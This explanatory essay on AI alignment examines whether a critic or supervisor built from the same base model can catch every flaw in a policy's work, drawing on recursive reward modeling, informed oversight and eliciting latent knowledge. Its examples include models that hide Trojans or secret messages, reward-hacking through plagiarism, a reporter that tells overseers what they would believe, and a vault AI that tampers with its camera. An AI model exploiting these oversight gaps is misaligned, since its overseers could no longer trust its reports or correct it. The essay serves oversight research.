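# The argument that an evaluation assistant built from a model matches that model's capability

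## How an assistant is built from the model it checks

An evaluation assistant is an AI system that helps a person judge another AI system's output, for instance by pointing out a bug in a program or an invalid step in a proof. Researchers have proposed such assistants since about 2016, mainly for models whose work people cannot check unaided. Several of the proposals build the assistant from the same underlying model as the system it checks. Their supporters often argue that, because of this common origin, the assistant should be able to spot any flaw the system can produce. If this capability-match claim is false, people could approve work that neither they nor their assistant understood.

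Developers make a modern language model in stages. They first pretrain a network only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the right name, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. To make a base model respond to requests, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

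The next stage uses human judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers and fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs from the resulting models on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a person would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the policy toward answers that scored well. No person labeled anything in this step, so the policy learned from people only through the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs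 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. Human judgment still matters most for problems where no such program exists.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list several reasons why a person may be unable to judge an outcome directly. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or too complex, like a corporate network or a folded protein. The effects may arrive late, as when someone releases a new gene into an ecosystem. A person who cannot judge an output will still tend to react to it, and that reaction goes into the training data. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues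 (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but are flawed in ways that exploit their biases.

Their remedy is the critique, a written statement of a specific flaw that a person can check. In one example, the source passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out, in its last words, to be "Minecraft Steve." A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting. Someone who had skimmed the passage might well have accepted the summary, but with the critique they only need to check one line.

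### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues (2018) turn the idea of assisted judgment into a training procedure called recursive reward modeling. It starts with ordinary reward modeling. A user judges the outputs of an agent A₁ without help, a reward model learns from those judgments, and A₁ trains against the reward model. A₁ then helps the user judge the outputs of a second agent, A₂, and these assisted judgments train the reward model for A₂. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ assists the user while agent Aₖ is in training. The user gives the feedback at every stage, but does a smaller share of the evaluation as k grows.

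The help can consist of background information, summaries of large amounts of data, an interpretation of Aₖ's internal workings, or answers to sub-problems that the user has separated out. Aₖ₋₁ trains on assisting with the evaluation of Aₖ, which is a different task from the one Aₖ itself performs.

In the paper's fantasy-author example, a developer wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Feedback is slow and expensive because someone has to read and judge each whole novel, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each task deals with one aspect of the book and requires far less text than the book itself. Leike and colleagues remark that most educated people could do these tasks, so the assistant can also learn them through reward modeling, from people who could not have written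 the novel. In a second example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, while an assistant reviews whether the experiments were done properly and whether the text reports them accurately.

For two agents the structure can be written compactly. A₂ proposes an output x, A₁ responds with some assistance y, and the user decides whether x passes in the light of y, a verdict written φ(x, y). If the assistance takes the form of an objection, A₂ is looking for an output that survives every objection that A₁ could raise:

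$$\exists x\,\forall y.\ \varphi(x,y)$$

Both agents learn from the user's judgments, since the user assesses the assistance y as well as the output x. Each further level of recursion adds an alternating quantifier.

For this to work, Aₖ₋₁'s task must be simpler and narrower than Aₖ's, or the hierarchy gains nothing from one level to the next. The user must also split the evaluation into parts that cover everything important, because training may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks whether the novel's plot contradicts itself, nothing in the reward discourages contradictions. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the split and another could look for omissions.

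They leave open whether errors accumulate, with small mistakes by Aₖ₋₁ leading to larger ones in Aₖ. If this accumulation can be bounded, they think one could argue by induction that the whole hierarchy is trustworthy, since the user can vouch for A₁ and each trustworthy agent helps the user judge the next one soundly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, raises the same worry. It likens the procedure to iterated amplification, in which weaker systems answer simpler sub-questions and a person combines their answers to train a stronger system.

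### What "built from the same model" can mean

The procedure does not specify how the assistant is built. At least five arrangements fit the description "derived from the policy" or "built from the same model," and the argument that the assistant matches the model's capability is much stronger for some of them than for others.

The assistant may be an earlier agent that is weaker than the policy by design, as in the sequential version of recursive reward modeling. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) summarize the scheme as using previously trained agents to help train more powerful ones.

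Developers can also fine-tune two copies of one model, one to do the task and the other to judge it, so that the copies share all their earlier training. Developers have often built reward models in roughly this way. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a reward model that is itself a language model, built from the instruction-tuned model before the main language model trains against it. Such a reward model returns a score to a training process and does not explain anything to a person, but a developer could build a critic the same way.

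Developers can also avoid the fork and train one network both to answer questions and to evaluate answers. Saunders and colleagues used human demonstrations to train a single model to answer questions, say whether an answer contained flaws, write critiques, judge whether a critique was valid, and revise answers. They expected that the critic would therefore "know about" any mistake that the answerer knew about. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports a similar arrangement in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), but with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced separate scoring models with the policy network itself, which evaluates outputs against written rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the network's judging along with its other abilities.

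A network trained to do a task may still need separate training to judge solutions to it. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a single policy that breaks tasks into subtasks, solves them and evaluates the solutions, and presents evidence that each of these three abilities needs its own training signal.

A closer arrangement gives one network two output heads. A head is the final part of a network, which turns its internal representations into a particular kind of output. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this version in a written conversation with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. One head chooses actions and earns reward when people, with assistance, approve of the expected consequences. The other answers questions about those actions, such as what will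 happen to the temperature of a room if someone turns a machine on, and earns reward when people, also with assistance, find the answers accurate. Alfour first pictured a supervisor fine-tuned on top of the policy at short intervals, to keep the gap between them small. Christiano replied that the network's internals are trained for both jobs at once. The answering head also sees everything the acting head sees, including the result each time the policy uses a calculator or some other tool. He noted that this departed from Leike's plan.

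The simplest arrangement uses the policy's own weights with a different prompt. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) prints such a prompt, which tells a model to act as an impartial judge of two answers, explain its comparison, and disregard the answers' length and order. *RightDiff* (2026) puts prompted judges in a separate category because they haven't been trained specifically to judge, and describes them as prone to stylistic shortcuts. The prompted judges in its comparison are off-the-shelf models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that assess other models' answers, but a developer could give the same instruction to a copy of the policy.

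| How the assistant is made | Weights | Later training | Data | Context while judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier, weaker agent | An older version, or another network | Ends before the policy's latest training | Lacks what the policy has learned from since | Only what someone passes on |
| Separate fine-tune of the same base model | Same starting point, then different | Different | Same pretraining text, different fine-tuning examples | Only what someone passes on |
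| One network trained on both tasks | Same | Same | Same | Only what someone passes on |
| Two heads on shared weights | Same except for the heads | Same for the shared part | Same | Same, tool results included, in Christiano's version |
| Same weights, different prompt | Same | Same, though perhaps none of it in judging | Same | The judging prompt, plus what someone passes on |

"Context" in the table means the text and tool results available to a model while it works. In most of the arrangements, the assistant shares much less of the policy's context than of its weights. An assistant with the same weights as the policy may still be given only the finished answer, without the hours of searches and failed attempts that led to it.

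An assistant can also move from one row to another over time. A copy of the policy matches it at first, but if the policy trains for another month while the copy stays frozen, the copy becomes an earlier, weaker agent.

Leike and colleagues mainly describe a sequential process in which a weaker agent helps train a stronger one. They add that in practice it may make more sense to train all the agents jointly, so that each trains on the right kind of input, and that the agents may share parameters "or even be copies of the same agent" playing different sides of an adversarial game. Only the versions with shared parameters or copies give much reason to expect the assistant to be as capable as the policy.

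### Easier to judge, or as able to judge

In discussions of these schemes, it is easy to confuse the claim that judging is easier than producing, which compares two tasks, with the claim that the judge is as capable as the producer, which compares two systems. Either can be true without the other. A referee may find the gap in a proof that she could never have written, so judging can be easier even when the judge is less capable. Conversely, if one of two equally good programmers hides a backdoor in a large codebase, the other may never find it.

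The sequential version of recursive reward modeling needs only the claim about tasks. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behavior. "Easier" may mean less labor, fewer insights, or something like the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. They concede that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the user also demands an explanation. Aₖ₋₁ can therefore be less capable than Aₖ, as long as evaluation is easier by enough to make up for the difference in ability.

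If the assistant is a copy of the policy, there may be no difference in ability between them. But equal ability is enough to catch the policy's flaws only if spotting a flaw is no harder than producing one, so the argument still depends on the claim about tasks.

Saunders and colleagues rely on both claims and state them separately. They expect the answerer and critic to be equally capable because one network does both jobs. They also assume that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original output, and give the example that confirming a bug in code is easier than finding one. This second assumption gives a reason to think that people can check a critique once they have it, but not that the critic will find the flaw.

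Experimental results can cause the same confusion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports training runs that paired policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, then rated the resulting policies with a separate reference evaluator. When the policy had 4 billion parameters, judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning kept producing better policies as their size increased beyond the policy's own. The effect of size was less regular for judges that reasoned first. The paper rightly and explicitly declines to conclude from this that judging is harder than producing answers. The experiment compares judges only with one another, and a larger model would probably have been better at producing the answers too.

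## The view that a shared base model gives matched capability

The shortest statement of the capability-match claim is a sentence by Saunders and colleagues, who expected their critic to share the answerer's knowledge of its mistakes because joint training leaves "no capability asymmetry" between the two roles. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper on recursive reward modeling and a co-author of this later one, has since supplied most of the missing steps in talks, interviews and posts. Put together, the argument runs:

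1. The assistant starts with the policy's knowledge.
2. Whatever later training or resources add to the policy, developers can add to the assistant too.
3. Recognizing a flaw takes no more ability than producing an output that contains it.
4. Developers can train the assistant to report what it recognizes in a form that people can check.
5. So the assistant can show a person any flaw that the policy can produce.

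### What supports the premises

Premise 1 is the most secure, since even separately fine-tuned models start with whatever pretraining taught their common base. Leike relied on this in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. He had described one model that flags buggy code and another that describes the bugs, and Wiblin asked how anyone could know that both were aware of the same things. Leike answered that he was picturing the same base model for both.

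The policy then gains skills in reinforcement learning, and its developer may give it tools and hours of computing time. Premise 2 depends on the developer controlling all of this and being able to give the assistant the same. Leike suggested to Wiblin that the assistant for checking a textbook could be a future version of ChatGPT that browses the web, checks facts and reads a pile of books first. He also expected that spending more computation on assisting the evaluators would improve their evaluations. The premise is only that developers *can* keep the assistant as capable as the policy. With one jointly trained network much of this happens automatically, but with separate models the developer has to do it.

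Premise 3 is the modest form of the claim about tasks, that judging work is no harder than producing it. It is most appealing for flaws that a model plants on purpose. In July 2023, talking to Daniel Filan on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, Leike imagined a model that hides a Trojan (malicious code) in a program it is writing. The model would know about the Trojan because it planted it, and a second copy, suitably trained, would "presumably" write a critique that exposes it.

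That "presumably" hides a difference between the two copies. The first copy knows where the Trojan is because it chose the place, and this choice is not in the weights that the copies share. The second copy has to find the Trojan by reading the program. It has the same skill that went into devising the Trojan, and premise 3 assumes that this skill is enough. In a December 2022 post, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike himself describes a case where this assumption may fail. He considers code that is too risky to run before reviewing it, and concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

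Leike supported premise 4 with an argument he gave Filan about fine-tuning. Suppose developers train a discriminator, a model that only says whether an output is good or flawed. Fine-tuning can adjust all the network's weights at once, so it can draw on information anywhere in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. By Leike's rough calculation, if a single neuron's activation indicated bad code, the number of labeled examples needed to find that neuron would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 30 examples would be enough to pick out one neuron in a billion. He added that real networks do not work like this. Information spread across many neurons would presumably take more data to recover, though perhaps still a feasible amount.

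However, premise 4 requires a critique, and a discriminator gives a person nothing to check. Leike proposed building a discriminator and a critic from the same base model and counting how often the discriminator flags a flaw that the critic fails to mention. If this is rare, developers have some reason to think that the critic mentions the flaws the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues had already made a first measurement of this kind and found no clear sign that critics catch up with discriminators as models grow.

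### Flaws the policy knows about, and all flaws

The argument's conclusion covers any flaw the policy can produce. Saunders and colleagues make a more careful claim, which covers only mistakes that the answerer knows about. The capability-match claim therefore has two versions. In the weak version, the assistant can show people every flaw that the policy knows about, meaning every flaw that information inside the network marks as a flaw. In the strong version, it can show them every flaw in the policy's work.

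A common origin supports the weak version far better. Suppose a model has picked up a false belief about how two drugs interact and writes it into a treatment plan. A copy with the same false belief will find nothing wrong with the plan. Premise 3 is false here, because the model made the error out of ignorance, and recognizing it takes knowledge that neither copy has. To find such errors, the assistant has to know more than the model did when it wrote the plan, for instance by looking up the interaction or working through the pharmacology more slowly.

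Leike mostly has the weak version in mind. He told Wiblin that one goal was to get very good at finding all the bugs the model knows about. He hoped models would learn to avoid mistakes, or at least those they know are mistakes, whereas ordinary human feedback teaches them to avoid only the mistakes people would catch. He was more cautious with Filan, saying that a critic helps a person find the problems the AI system would itself have written down, which might not be all the problems it knows about.

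How strong a version of the claim a plan needs depends on what the assistant is for. The weak version is enough for a monitor meant to catch sabotage, because a saboteur knows what it is doing. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) imagines a "fully elicited" monitor, which applies all its ability to detection. He argues that if detecting shady behavior is easier than producing it, an agent of similar size could not get away with anything. His broader thesis is that eliciting models' full capabilities would solve much of the problem of deception. He calls this a bold claim and invites his audience to disagree.

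Recursive reward modeling needs something close to the strong version, at least when assisted human judgments are the only source of reward and the flaws in question raise an output's score. Training strengthens whatever scores well, even if nothing in the network marks it as a flaw. If a way of simplifying medical evidence misleads readers, and neither the policy nor its assistant detects this, the reward may still favor it because readers like simple answers.

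Leike's plan to automate research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, depends least on matched capability. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he writes that an automated researcher does not have to point out every flaw it knows about in a proposal, as long as people have some other way to find the rest. He adds that people should mistrust its work anyway and discard what they cannot rigorously evaluate. The work could continue even if the weak version of the view were false, though less of it would survive review.

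### Why the argument appeals

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) showed researchers a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks that AI can do rises as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expects reinforcement learning from human feedback to start failing around the point where the two lines cross.

An assistant built from each new base model improves whenever the policy does, so the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees need not grow. In the interview, Wiblin summed this up as a checker that becomes more sophisticated at the same rate as the things it has to check, and Leike agreed that this was the basic idea. A fixed assistant would only raise the capability level beyond which people can no longer evaluate the policy. Sharing a base model avoids a regress, because if supervising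 a model always took a more capable model, that one would need a supervisor too, and the most capable model would have none. The developer has also already paid for the pretraining, which is usually a large part of the cost of a new model.

The same reasoning leads people to be patient with weak results. In the 2024 talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment in which people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and researchers trained a critic to point them out. The critic missed far fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. In a harder test, people judged whether model-written code was correct without running it. Those who had the critic's help did slightly better on average, but the difference was small and could have been noise. Leike hoped that a better pretrained model would give a stronger critic and a clearer effect. It may well do so, but if developers also build the next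 policy from that model, the policy's bugs will probably be harder to find. The most relevant measure is therefore how well a critic does against a policy of its own generation.

### The induction over generations

Somebody also has to train the assistant and check its work. In the 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels. Level one contains tasks that people can reliably evaluate alone. Level two contains tasks that people can evaluate with an assistant that does only level-one work. Writing a large codebase is an example, because a person can confirm a bug once an assistant points it out. Level three contains tasks that people need help evaluating from an assistant whose own work is on level two. For instance, if the only way to prove that a bug exists is to write a complicated test case, people may need a second assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

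Leike and colleagues sketched this induction in 2018. Leike described a similar chain over generations of models to Wiblin, saying that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next model, "GPT-N+1," is a much easier problem. An aligned system as smart as the human researchers could take over that work and repeat it for each successor. At each step, people would have to be confident that the new model was aligned enough to help align the next.

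A shared base model supports only part of this chain. Let Pₙ be the policy of generation n, and Aₙ an assistant built from the same base model. The induction then has two steps:

$$A_{n-1}\ \text{trustworthy}\;\Rightarrow\;A_n\ \text{trustworthy}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{sound judgment of }P_n$$

Matched capability supports the second arrow, since Aₙ should be able to follow whatever Pₙ does, but not the first. Aₙ is as new and untested as Pₙ, and people can trust it only as far as they can check its critiques, alone or with help from the older and weaker Aₙ₋₁. In the original, sequential form of recursive reward modeling, people already trust the assistant, but it may not be able to keep up with the policy.

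Even if both arrows mostly hold, errors may build up along the way. Leike and colleagues suggested that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes and counteract them, might dampen small errors before they spread. A toy model shows how much depends on this. Let εₖ be the share of serious flaws that get past the evaluators at level k. Suppose that each level adds some new errors δ and multiplies those it inherits by a factor r:

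$$\varepsilon_k = r\,\varepsilon_{k-1}+\delta$$

Sharing a base model does not determine r, and the share of missed flaws depends heavily on r. In a chain that starts with no inherited errors and adds 1 percent at each level, that share never rises above 2 percent if r is 0.5, however long the chain is. If r is 1.5, it reaches almost 5 percent at the third level and passes 13 percent at the fifth.

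Filan raised a concern that such a calculation would not detect. People might accidentally train the first assistant to write critiques that merely sound good. With its help, they would get better at selecting such critiques, which they would then use to train the next assistant. He called this a second "fixed point" of the process, as stable as the intended one, and the people involved would see their error rate falling. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and important. He proposed testing for it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the assisted evaluators catch it.

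A related difficulty in the 2023 talk is that people have to know a task's level before they can tell whether to trust an assistant with it, and the assistant may be the better judge of that level. It could behave well on tasks that people can check and badly on the others. Leike suggested checking the assistant's work recursively with some probability, but said he did not know how people would reliably identify a task's level.

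He also doubts that the chain has to be long. Level two alone would give people all the alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm if someone pointed them out. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he writes that recursive reward modeling "won’t scale indefinitely" and only has to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. A chain of two or three levels might still work at a value of r that would make a chain of ten fail.

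### Leike's position in 2026

In the same 2022 post, Leike wrote that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with assistants have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI systems that generate the work. He also discussed a case in which equal capability does not help. An AI system uses very detailed predictions of biological processes to design a drug, but cannot explain why the drug works. Even with an assistant of similar ability, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without trials, and trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear.

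His reply is about programs, where the parallel case is code that relies on an intuition the model cannot justify. The assistant can still point out that evidence is missing, and people can then reject the code. This works whether the intuition was sound or the model was trying to sneak in a bug. However, people lose some good work this way and must use slower methods or do the task themselves. The rule is sensible, but it depends much less on matched capability than the argument about Trojans does, because a considerably weaker assistant could often notice that a justification was missing.

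By January 2026, his case no longer included the argument from matched capability. In his post *Alignment is not solved*, he says he is more optimistic than he has ever been, largely because Anthropic's newer models had behaved much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to draw misbehavior out of another and a third judges the result. But he considers overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand an unsolved problem. His team worked for much of 2025 on overseeing hard, "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, but did not make much progress and did not really know why. Their best guess was that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels, so their techniques had little to add.

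The plan in the post is to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as people are, and to have it work out how to align something smarter. Leike argues that people can supervise this researcher because they can read and understand work in their own field. Earlier he had hoped to raise the overseer to the level of the policy. He does not withdraw the older argument, but the plan no longer depends on it for the first automated researcher, because that policy stays close enough to human level for experts to follow it. The difficulty returns once that researcher has to oversee a successor more capable than itself.

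Leike and his colleagues have since set automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) explained that they did so because most alignment research takes taste to evaluate. Progress on scalable oversight would let the automated researchers take on fuzzier problems, where people can provide only weak supervision.

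## The view that matched capability has to be built in

Leike expected the assistant to keep up with the policy largely because both come from the same base model. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, also wants an overseer that has all of the policy's knowledge, but he does not think a shared base model is enough to produce one. The policy keeps learning after the two models diverge, both in later training and during a single task. Developers therefore have to design the assistant to have access to that knowledge, and Christiano thinks the assistant might not use it even then.

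### Informed oversight

In 2016 Christiano described the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer trains a less capable agent by scoring its outputs. An overseer that is more capable overall can still lack particular knowledge that the agent has, and one missing fact may be enough for the overseer to reward bad work.

In his original example, the overseer wants the agent to create original art but cannot tell an original picture from a plagiarized one. The agent can tell because it knows where it got the picture. The overseer might recognize the plagiarism if it saw the two pictures side by side, but it does not know which of millions of pictures to check.

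Suppose, for example, that the agent can either paint an original picture worth 0.6 or copy an obscure one that would be worth 0.9 if it were original but is worth nothing as a copy. The overseer believes that 2 percent of the pictures it sees are copies, so it marks every picture down by 2 percent. The agent's own picture then scores 0.59 and the copy scores 0.88, so training teaches the agent to copy.

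Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a condition that would rule this out. The overseer's estimate has to be efficient relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict in which direction the estimate will be wrong. If U(y) is the true value of an output y, and R(y) is the score that the overseer gives it, one can write this as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[R(y)-U(y)\big]=0\quad\text{for every output } y \text{ the agent could choose}$$

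When the condition holds, an agent that aims for a high score is also aiming for real value, as far as it can tell. In the art example the condition fails, because the agent knows that the copy's score is 0.88 too high. Better statistics on plagiarism would not help. If the overseer learned that half of all excellent pictures were copies, it could halve their scores and be right on average, but an excellent original would still get the same score as an excellent copy.

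Extra intelligence does not necessarily close the gap either. Arbital gives the example of a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a string counts as good only if it is the function's output for some input that begins with 111. The agent can quickly produce a good string by picking such an input and computing the output. An overseer who sees only the string cannot tell whether it is good, even if the overseer is much smarter than the agent. The copy that has to find Leike's imagined Trojan is in a similar position.

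In the SHA-256 case, the agent could settle the matter by revealing its input. Hidden flaws are harder. If the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages, anyone who knows how to decode a message can show that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The agent that hid the message could write the perfect critique but has no reason to. The overseer could reward the agent for revealing such flaws, but a comment on the Arbital page points out that an agent that also chooses the outputs would then favor outputs with a lot to reveal.

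In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders, later the first author of the paper on self-critiquing models, proposed making up for rare detection with larger penalties. In the art example, the overseer could compare each picture with one other, drawn at random from ten million. It would catch a given copy one time in ten million, so it would make the penalty ten million times as large, and the expected penalty would be the same as if it caught every copy. Saunders assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the agent, and that the agent understands how the penalties work. The second assumption is a strong one for a network that learns by trial and error, since it would probably never encounter the penalty.

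An overseer could also refuse to reward anything it does not understand. Christiano objects that this would permanently rule out a large range of things that AI could do for people. For example, an AI system might propose a design for a particle accelerator and defend it with an inscrutable argument about physics, and the overseer would have to turn it down. Christiano looks for methods that developers can use while still competing with others who are less careful.

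Showing the overseer everything the policy trained on is also not enough. The policy learned through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors, and an overseer who studies the same data may not find the same regularities. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to define an overseer without this weakness, as a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes that the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether an idealized version of it has this property.

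Arbital mentions another approach: letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes. The overseer could then use all the information that the agent used. But it would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and a network's internal activations are not in a language that an outsider can read.

### Two heads on one network

The two-headed design, which Christiano described to Gabriel Alfour in December 2022, does not need an outsider. The supervising head (the assistant) can use whatever the shared layers represent for the planning head (the policy). A network that had just copied a picture would presumably carry some trace of the source in its activations, and the supervising head would have access to it.

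According to *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, both heads train on the same episodes. The person who scores the supervising head's answers can ask that head further questions to find out how good an answer is and how it compares with other possible answers.

Alfour asked what would happen if the planner made its predictions with an outside tool, such as a calculator. Christiano replied that the person and the supervising head first judge whether using the calculator seems like a good idea, given what they know at that point. If the planner goes ahead, both heads see the result, so the planner never has a number the supervisor lacks. The planner would also probably earn a low reward if it used the calculator to learn something that would help it kill everyone but would not help anyone understand its plan.

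A calculator is a trivial case, but the same rule would cover a web search, a laboratory result or the output of a program that ran for a week.

Christiano wants the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs, though he does not expect it to foresee every consequence of a plan. He gave Alfour a reason to expect this level of correctness. Training reduces a loss, which is a measure of error, and the supervising head can always report what the planner believes. Training should therefore settle on another way of answering only if it achieves a lower loss.

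The weak point of this argument is that a person determines the loss, so an answer that an assisted person finds accurate may get a lower loss than the true one. Christiano knew this, and told Alfour that his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor does not use in its answers.

### Whether the planner could outgrow the supervisor

Alfour doubted that the supervisor would keep up with the AI it supervises. He expected that people would eventually need AI systems to propose plans drastic enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI, and nobody can train a supervisor by carrying out such plans to see what happens. In his example, a supervisor and the people it assists can judge plans that reach up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans of that length. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and recommends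 a harmful plan on that scale, which the supervisor and the people approve.

Christiano replied that the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains its new ability. The planner has not practiced on plans that last for years any more than the supervisor has, so it must have acquired the ability in some other way. He suggested several ways, such as deductive reasoning or a procedure that the planner learned by looking a few steps ahead and that still works for many steps. A supervisor could use either to judge a long plan. He challenged Alfour to name any mechanism, and promised to try to explain why it would help the supervisor too.

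Alfour's candidate was learning by acting in the world. A model might look up teaching techniques on the internet and try them out. If the first nine fail and the tenth works, the model has gained a heuristic it could not have reached by thought alone. He expected that after enough such experience, the model would develop new heuristics faster and faster, without having to store them in its weights. Christiano answered that the supervisor learns from the same experiments. The tenth trial is as informative for a head that judges teaching plans as for one that proposes them.

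Christiano's reply holds up, but only for his own design. Alfour did not name a mechanism that would help the planner alone, and the two heads share so much that it is hard to think of one. Without the shared data, however, Alfour's example works as he intended. A separate assistant that was not given data from the ten trials has no information about which technique succeeded, even if it started from the same base model. Christiano's reply therefore does not defend Leike's plan, which does not share data in this way, or present-day assistants that lack the policy's tools and context. The supervisor would also need access to the heuristics that Alfour imagined outside the weights, perhaps in files of notes.

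Christiano also did not show that the supervisor would learn everything it could. A way of reasoning about the distant future might develop in the planner because it helps with short tasks, where people can give good feedback. The supervising head may not use it to answer questions about distant consequences, since that depends on how the head generalizes from its own training. Christiano kept asking why the heads would differ. That was a fair question to raise about Alfour's story, but people who rely on the supervisor would want a positive reason to expect no difference.

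Alfour then raised a different worry, that a planner that uses tools and stores information in the world gradually becomes part of a larger system, and its own beliefs matter less and less. Christiano discussed the simplest version, in which the planner writes a successor that takes over its job. People would hope that the planner aligns the successor, just as they tried to align the planner. Someone might say that the first AI is hard to align because it will build a second one that is hard to align. Christiano wanted to know what makes the second one hard to align, since pointing to a third would only defer the question.

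Alfour's answer was that people see less and less of the relevant computation as the system grows. Christiano asked how this differed from people doing more of their own thinking with computers. Alfour said it did not. In his view, language, writing and calculators have already led people to pursue things further and further from reproductive fitness, which evolution selected them for, and machine learning will produce similar changes much faster. Christiano replied that people never cared about fitness, so learning to talk was not obviously a failure to get what they wanted. He added that AI systems would also get faster at dealing with such changes, and that Alfour would have to show why the problem would grow faster than the solution. Alfour agreed that he needed to show this, but they had only half an hour left and moved on to other subjects.

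They did agree in principle on one limit of the two-headed design. A network that uses even a very simple workspace, such as pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the network itself. The network and workspace together might deliberately disempower everyone even though nothing inside the network represented that fact. A supervising head can report only what its network represents, so it could not report this harm. Even the weak version of the capability-match claim would not cover the harm, because it would not be among the flaws that the policy knows about.

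### Knowing and reporting

Even if the network does represent the danger, the supervising head may not report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyzed this possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a year before Christiano's conversation with Alfour. They imagine an AI system that controls the locks and other devices in a vault protecting a diamond. The system considers long sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. A sequence that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a tampered camera can look just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

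To predict the video correctly in the second kind of case, the network has to take the tampering into account, so in that sense it already has the information people need. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation as the prediction to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and have to hope it will also answer truthfully in the others.

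The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One is the direct translator, which takes what the network has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it. Let z be the network's internal state, v the predicted video and a the sequence of actions. If T stands for translation and H for human inference, the training data guarantee only that

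$$T(z)=H(v,a)\quad\text{on every training example}$$

Both reporters give the same answers on the training data, so they have the same loss and training does not favor the honest one. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and the translator does not, so the simulator has a lower loss. Otherwise, their answers differ only when a clever plan fools people, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

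A lack of ability does not cause this failure, since the reporter shares the network, the data and the internal computation, which is everything the two-headed design can provide. Greater capability could even make the failure worse, because a more capable network may be better at predicting what people will believe.

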